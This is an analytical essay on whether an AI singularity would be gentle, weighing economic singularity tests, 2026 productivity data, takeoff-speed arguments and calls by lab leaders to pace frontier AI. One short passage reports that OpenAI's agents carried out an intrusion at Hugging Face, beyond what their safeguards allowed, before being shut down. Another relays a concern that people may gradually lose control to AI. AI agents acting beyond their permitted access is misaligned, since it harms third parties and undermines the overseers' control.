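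The thesis also fits some workplaces much better than others. At Anthropic, the share of AI research tasks that Claude led rose from under 1% to more than a quarter in six months. The staff were AI experts who could change their own procedures, and no regulator had to approve anything. For an intelligence explosion, AI would only need to spread through a few such companies, so slow diffusion in hospitals and schools isn't evidence against one. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that better models also require experience from the outside world, which accumulates only as fast as events there unfold.

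In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their earlier work suggest. Both thought AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks yet still fail at some mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

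The two sides still disagree mainly about whether such AI is near. Today's adoption figures can't settle that, because both expected AI to spread unevenly at this point. The figures are, however, evidence against the claim that the economy has already passed through a singularity.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) proposes a way to check whether one is coming. He notes that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014 without any comparable change in economic growth. Consumers still need food, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. The better cheap information can replace these things, the more it can speed up growth.

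Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose an economy makes one unit of output from one unit of information and one of everything else, and both matter equally at the start. If information then grows a million-fold and nothing else changes, output almost doubles with an elasticity of 0.5, rises 1,000-fold with an elasticity of 1, and rises 250,000-fold with an elasticity of 2.

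Nordhaus put this into a standard growth model. If one ignores wear and tear on machines, output grows at the rate

g = φ(h + s·Y/K) + (1 − φ)n

where φ is capital's share of income, h is how fast information technology improves, s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K is output per unit of capital, and n is the growth of the labour force. When the elasticity is below 1, φ shrinks towards zero and growth falls to n, however good computers become. When it is above 1, φ rises towards 1. Growth then approaches h + s·Y/K, and Y/K itself keeps rising at the rate h, because better information capital produces more output, which pays for more information capital. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and technology that improved by 10% a year, growth went off the chart after about 70 years.

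The growth rate in this model rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. Output grows faster than an exponential and slower than a hyperbola. Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity, and in the simulation growth exceeded that rate when capital's share of income passed 80%.

A world on this path should differ from an ordinary one in several measurable ways, and Nordhaus checked six of them against American data up to about 2015.

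| What a singularity requires | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and had slowed since | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
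| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, slowly | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Official statistics miss a productivity boom | No sign of one in industries that use computers | Negative |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. He also studied 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929 and found that goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This matters for an AI ability that every competitor comes to have. If the price of AI answers falls twentyfold in a year and people buy ten times as many, they spend half as much on them, and AI makes up a smaller share of the economy even though everyone uses it more. So far, use has grown faster than prices have fallen. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, though that is equivalent to only about 0.3% of US output.

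The tests would give little warning if AI changed suddenly. An elasticity measured over the past seventy years shows how well machines such as spreadsheets and industrial robots replaced people, and Nordhaus saw no reason why it should stay constant. A machine that could do a new class of work would raise the elasticity. His hundred-year estimates also assume that the slow trends of the past continue, but the question is whether AI will break them. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepts the tests as evidence against an early singularity but would still give it a meaningful probability. Another notes that the tests rest on a fairly short run of data and a model with strong assumptions. They are good evidence about the years they cover, which is roughly what Nordhaus claimed when he called them a running scoreboard.

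#### The scoreboard in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now monitors three of the six tests, along with others such as interest rates and electricity generation. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because a singularity might raise or lower it, and the elasticity because nobody can measure it reliably from month to month. In July 2026, two of its twelve indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

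The strong evidence came from capital's share of income and from the share of software and research in the capital stock. It is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers compare each indicator with simulations in which its trend went flat in 2010. They call the evidence mild if the real value is in the top 20% of the simulations and strong if it is in the top 5%. An indicator that keeps climbing as it did before 2010 will therefore count as evidence eventually, and both of these had long been climbing. Chance alone should put two or three of the twelve indicators in the top 20%. Six were there, but three of those measure some form of information capital and probably move together. Output and productivity growth, which a singularity would have to raise, were neutral.

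### The dispute over productivity

The latest productivity figures look better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6%, and such a large revision is a reason not to rely on a single quarter. Over the full year, growth was 2.4%. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, which brings it back to about its post-war norm, an average of 2.2% since 1947.

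Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is further evidence of the rising capital share that Nordhaus looks for, though workers' share began falling long before chatbots.

The pickup in productivity since the end of 2019 also began too early for AI to explain all of it, because ChatGPT came out three years later. Carollo and colleagues think it probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that credits much of it to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. In the Chinese article that quotes Furman, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that none of the growth in 2024 and 2025 came from using labour and capital more efficiently, and that efficiency fell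 in 2026. He was speaking in July, before the strong third quarter.

Furman is more optimistic, but he estimates that AI may have added only about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and he expects growth of about 2.5% a year rather than the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) finds that AI has so far affected the economy mainly through spending, with signs of an effect on productivity visible only "if you squint". In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model, building data centres raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The stock market boom that came with it brought the total to 0.6%.

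Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that AI was already contributing a lot after he noticed that output in information and communication technology rose while employment there fell. One would expect that pattern if AI were doing some of the work, but Mihov attributes technology companies' job cuts to overhiring in the pandemic. Brown agrees that overhiring explains the earlier cuts but points out that the cuts have continued.

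Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, also argued in February that productivity was taking off. He has long described the effect of new technology as a J-curve. Companies first spend their employees' time on retraining and reorganising, which official statistics don't count as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Furman's struggling firms would be at the bottom of the J, and his successful tenth on the way up. The J-curve is plausible, and electricity followed a similar pattern. But unless someone says in advance when the rise should arrive, poor figures can always be taken to mean that it is still to come. As of July, the scoreboard from Brynjolfsson's own lab showed no break in productivity growth.

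Large gains could also be hard to see in the national figures. If a tenth of the economy became 20% more productive over three years and the rest stood still, productivity growth would rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly half the size of the revision to the third-quarter figure. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though its effect on the economy as a whole remains unclear. Executives have an obvious reason to tell investors this, but they would also say it if the gains were real and still confined to some firms.

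In June 2025, the newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* observed that the only real-world signs of Altman's short timeline were what chief executives said and how much they invested. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises an economic model that puts spending by the five largest data-centre companies at $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The model assumes that these firms invest to maximise their value, and calculates that average economic growth would have to rise from 2% to 7% a year to justify the spending.

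This shows what the companies would have to believe if they were basing their spending on careful calculation. They may instead be spending because each is afraid of falling behind the others, as competitors often are when something is becoming necessary just to stay in the market. Many of the British investors who put money into railways in the 1840s lost it, though the railways still changed the country.

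## Whether a smooth transition would be a gentle one

When Altman calls the singularity gentle, he could mean that change will come without jumps, that it will be slow, that people will see it coming, or that they will be able to cope with it. These four properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

Early on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The change was abrupt, but parliament had decided on it four years earlier, and for a while there were fewer accidents than usual because everyone drove so carefully. The carbon dioxide in the air has risen slowly, smoothly and much as scientists predicted, and governments still haven't stopped the rise. In early 2020, Covid infections followed a smooth curve that anyone could extend on a chart, but they doubled every few days, and hospitals couldn't double their beds that often.

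Scott Alexander makes the same point about AI in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), using Mount Everest as the example. Any two points a millimetre apart on its slopes are at nearly the same height, but the slopes are still steep enough to be dangerous for a skier.

### Three years to write a law

Suppose AI can do tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and the length of task it can handle doubles every three months, roughly the pace METR found for models released since 2024. There are no jumps, and each day's improvement is under 1%. A government starts work on a law to regulate what it sees as a clever assistant, and the law takes three years to come into effect. By then, AI can complete projects on its own that would take a skilled person 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

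In general, if an institution takes a time L to respond and the technology doubles every d, the technology grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Time needed to respond | Doubles every 3 months | Every 7 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (an urgent software fix) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 1 year (a company's budget) | 16 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 years (a law) | 4,096 | 35 | 2.8 |

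Three years is a fair assumption for how long a law takes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal didn't cover.

Foresight would only partly help. Officials who knew the trend could write their law for 4,096-hour tasks from the start, but they would have to persuade a parliament to regulate machines that nobody had seen. And if the doubling time turned out to be four months, the right figure would have been 512 hours. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

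### How fast a slow takeoff is

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a definition that economists could check. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

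Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. The world economy's fastest doubling on record took about 15 years, which is growth of just under 5% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff, which Bostrom would have called moderate, would begin with growth about four times as fast as that, and the next stage would be faster still.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked how often economic growth had violated Christiano's rule. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one before that, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that old are little better than guesses. The Industrial Revolution fit the rule, so it was a slow takeoff too.

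Christiano's main argument is that people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the real thing, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied that such precursors can exist without mattering. An almost-critical nuclear reactor existed only about an hour before the first critical one. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

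Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. The year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society, although it has improved at the same rate.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas AI companies work hard on whatever makes their products useful. They would be unlikely to miss an easy tenfold improvement. This is a good answer, and the companies have sold a long series of gradually better models. But the definition is based on world output, which can stay flat for much longer than the usefulness of AI.

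*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains why by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI produces 1% of output and grows tenfold a year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. Output doubles within one year before it has doubled over any four-year period, so this counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI's part grows at a constant rate and nobody makes a sudden discovery. If AI's part only tripled each year, the takeoff would barely qualify as slow.

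Growth statistics would therefore give little warning in the faster case. Yudkowsky expected even less, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market until the end. He gave the example of an AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, which would hardly help because design is no longer the slow step.

According to *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, people take "slow takeoff" to mean a long wait, but Christiano meant a smooth curve. A smooth takeoff could well reach superintelligence sooner, because useful early systems help build and pay for later ones.

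A smooth path would still have advantages, because researchers could test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and governments would have a chance to see what was happening. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument at length, in an attempt to understand OpenAI's thinking, and reports that the case was stronger than expected. The drawback is that many companies and countries would be competing throughout, and none of them could steer the process alone.

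Tom Davidson used a model in 2023 to predict that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. That is about 27 percentage points a year. Farming's share of American jobs fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, or about 0.4 points a year. Davidson was predicting what AI would be able to do, and employers would take longer to use it, but the delay would have to be very long for the two changes to happen at comparable speeds.

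### Why Altman thinks people will adapt

Altman is optimistic even though he expects progress to keep accelerating. He thinks people will cope because their jobs, their tools and the things they want all change together. When a machine makes something cheap, customers have money left to spend on other things, and other people can earn a living by providing them. Altman writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and he hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us and just as important to the people doing them. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but a much richer society could afford policies we can't consider now. People would also keep one advantage over machines, because other people care about them.

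His historical example, the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution, is better evidence that people adapt than that the transition is gentle. British output grew smoothly throughout the period, but the economic historian Robert Allen found that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Handloom weavers, who had to compete with power looms, lost more than half their weekly earnings. Most families eventually became far better off, but a weaver who was thirty in 1810 was unlikely to live to see it.

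Mowshowitz objects that this history is about tools, and superintelligence would not be a tool. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do others. If AI is better at everything, it will also be better at whatever new jobs people think of. He adds that nobody adapts to some things, such as decapitation. He also says that people still loving their families and swimming in lakes is a very low bar, because people did both in 1000 BC.

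Horses are the usual example of workers who adapted to new technology for a time and then could not. Railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. Lorries and tractors then did everything that horses did, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to 3 million in 1960.

Altman would presumably reply that nobody minds who pulls a cart, whereas people do care about other people. Chess supports this to some extent. Programs have beaten every human for two decades, and people still prefer to watch humans play. But this preference may support few jobs, since only a small number of players make a living from chess. Mowshowitz uses chess to argue against Altman's idea that people will merge with machines. Teams of a human and a computer were briefly stronger than computers alone, until the human no longer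 added anything.

Mowshowitz's other complaint is about Altman's plan, which is to solve the alignment problem, make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and rely on society to adapt. He thinks this leaves society to answer the hard questions, such as how people could hold on to power when they are no longer the most capable agents. In a later post, he wrote that there probably won't be a single moment when somebody hands control to machines, and that people would instead gradually lose the ability to change course. This is perhaps the best reason not to find a smooth transition reassuring, since there would be no particular day on which anyone had to make a decision.

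### The defence from slow diffusion

The best argument for a gentle transition comes from the history of technology rather than Altman's essay. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is sympathetic to his thesis because important inventions have taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the market. The case for AI as a normal technology relies on the same delays.

Delay helps because it lets people adapt by retiring. A career lasts about forty years, so roughly 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. The occupation can shrink at that rate without anybody losing a job, and would take 27 years to halve. If it halves in three years, it shrinks by about 21% a year, and most of the people who leave still have decades of work ahead of them.

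This is a strong defence where an employer, a regulator or a customer has to agree before anything changes, but a much weaker one where nobody does. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system, while a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers can start using AI today.

### Adaptation in 2026

Software security is therefore a useful test. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by the middle of that month, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a VulnCheck count cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity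 Magazine, November 2026). About 4% had a recorded fix, though maintainers may have repaired some of the others without telling anyone.

Large companies have kept up better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited ones. Defenders have adapted well enough to prevent a disaster so far, but they are still falling behind.

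The labour market is harder to read. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs. An occupation shrinks this way when people retire and aren't replaced, which is fairly gentle for everyone who already has a job but not at all gentle for graduates looking for their first.

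The report mentions AI only as a possible cause. The decline began a month after GPT-4 came out, when AI could do very little office work unaided, so something else must have started it. Interest rates had just risen from near zero to about 5%, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. But those explanations get weaker as the years pass, and AI has since become much better at office work.

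In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. The Budget Lab at Yale, also in 2025, looked at the mix of occupations across the whole economy and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT. Both could be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither study shows whether the people who missed out found comparable work elsewhere, as Altman's claim requires. The 4.4 million new jobs would be good evidence for his claim only if they paid about as well as the missing ones.

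The July intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is also mixed evidence. OpenAI could shut the agents down, but only after they had done something its safeguards should have prevented.

### The companies ask for limits

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) calls the transition a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei never described it as gentle. Altman changed his emphasis after the July intrusion. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" around its new abilities.

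On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asks for a way to slow down but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The companies want a government involved because of the dilemma in Axios' headline. Each might be happy to slow down if all the others did, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals.

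In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Even with that slowdown, he wrote, "Progress will still seem fast". The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes another principle as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests that a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it lets a much stronger model help build the next one.

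A compulsory wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so improvement could not reach infinity in a finite time. But progress wouldn't necessarily be slow. With a wait of 90 days, there could still be four generations a year, and if each were twice as good as the last, AI would double every three months, as it did in the example where it outpaced the three-year law. With a wait of 60 days, there could be six generations a year, which at the same rate of improvement per generation would make AI 64 times better.

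David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to an industry gaining control of its own regulation and using it to keep competitors out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that he is the person to control the race. Anthropic was ahead in it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

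Whether a slowdown would help the leader depends on who has to obey it. If every company halves its pace, a three-month lead becomes a six-month one. If only the leader slows down, its lead is gone within six months. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost a big one. So Sacks has identified a real danger, especially if the companies write the details themselves, though a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good one.

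On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity", and he asked how people were supposed to live through it. A week earlier, according to Stanciuc, he and Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. Now he also wanted shared limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that his confidence that labs could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had reached this conclusion with regret. He doesn't think the limits need to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

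Altman ended his June 2025 essay with the hope that we would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". He has not simply taken this back since, because the essay already said that society would have to set broad bounds on AI, and making rules is one way people adapt. Speed limits, for example, help make roads reasonably safe, and the need for them doesn't mean that driving is a mistake.

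But in the essay, Altman asked for limits on how people use AI and expected progress itself to keep accelerating. He now wants to limit the acceleration. He also wants people to remain able to "make good predictions about the future", and he told his interviewers that he couldn't make a confident one about 2029. He still seems to expect a continuous process, and he is as hopeful as ever about where it leads. However, he has given up the idea that people would find it manageable whatever its speed, which was the essay's justification for the word "gentle".

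If a gentle transition depends on limits, it also depends on how quickly people can agree on them. In their letter, the employees asked for tools that didn't exist in July. At a doubling every three months, four doublings would occur in each year that governments and companies spend building the tools.
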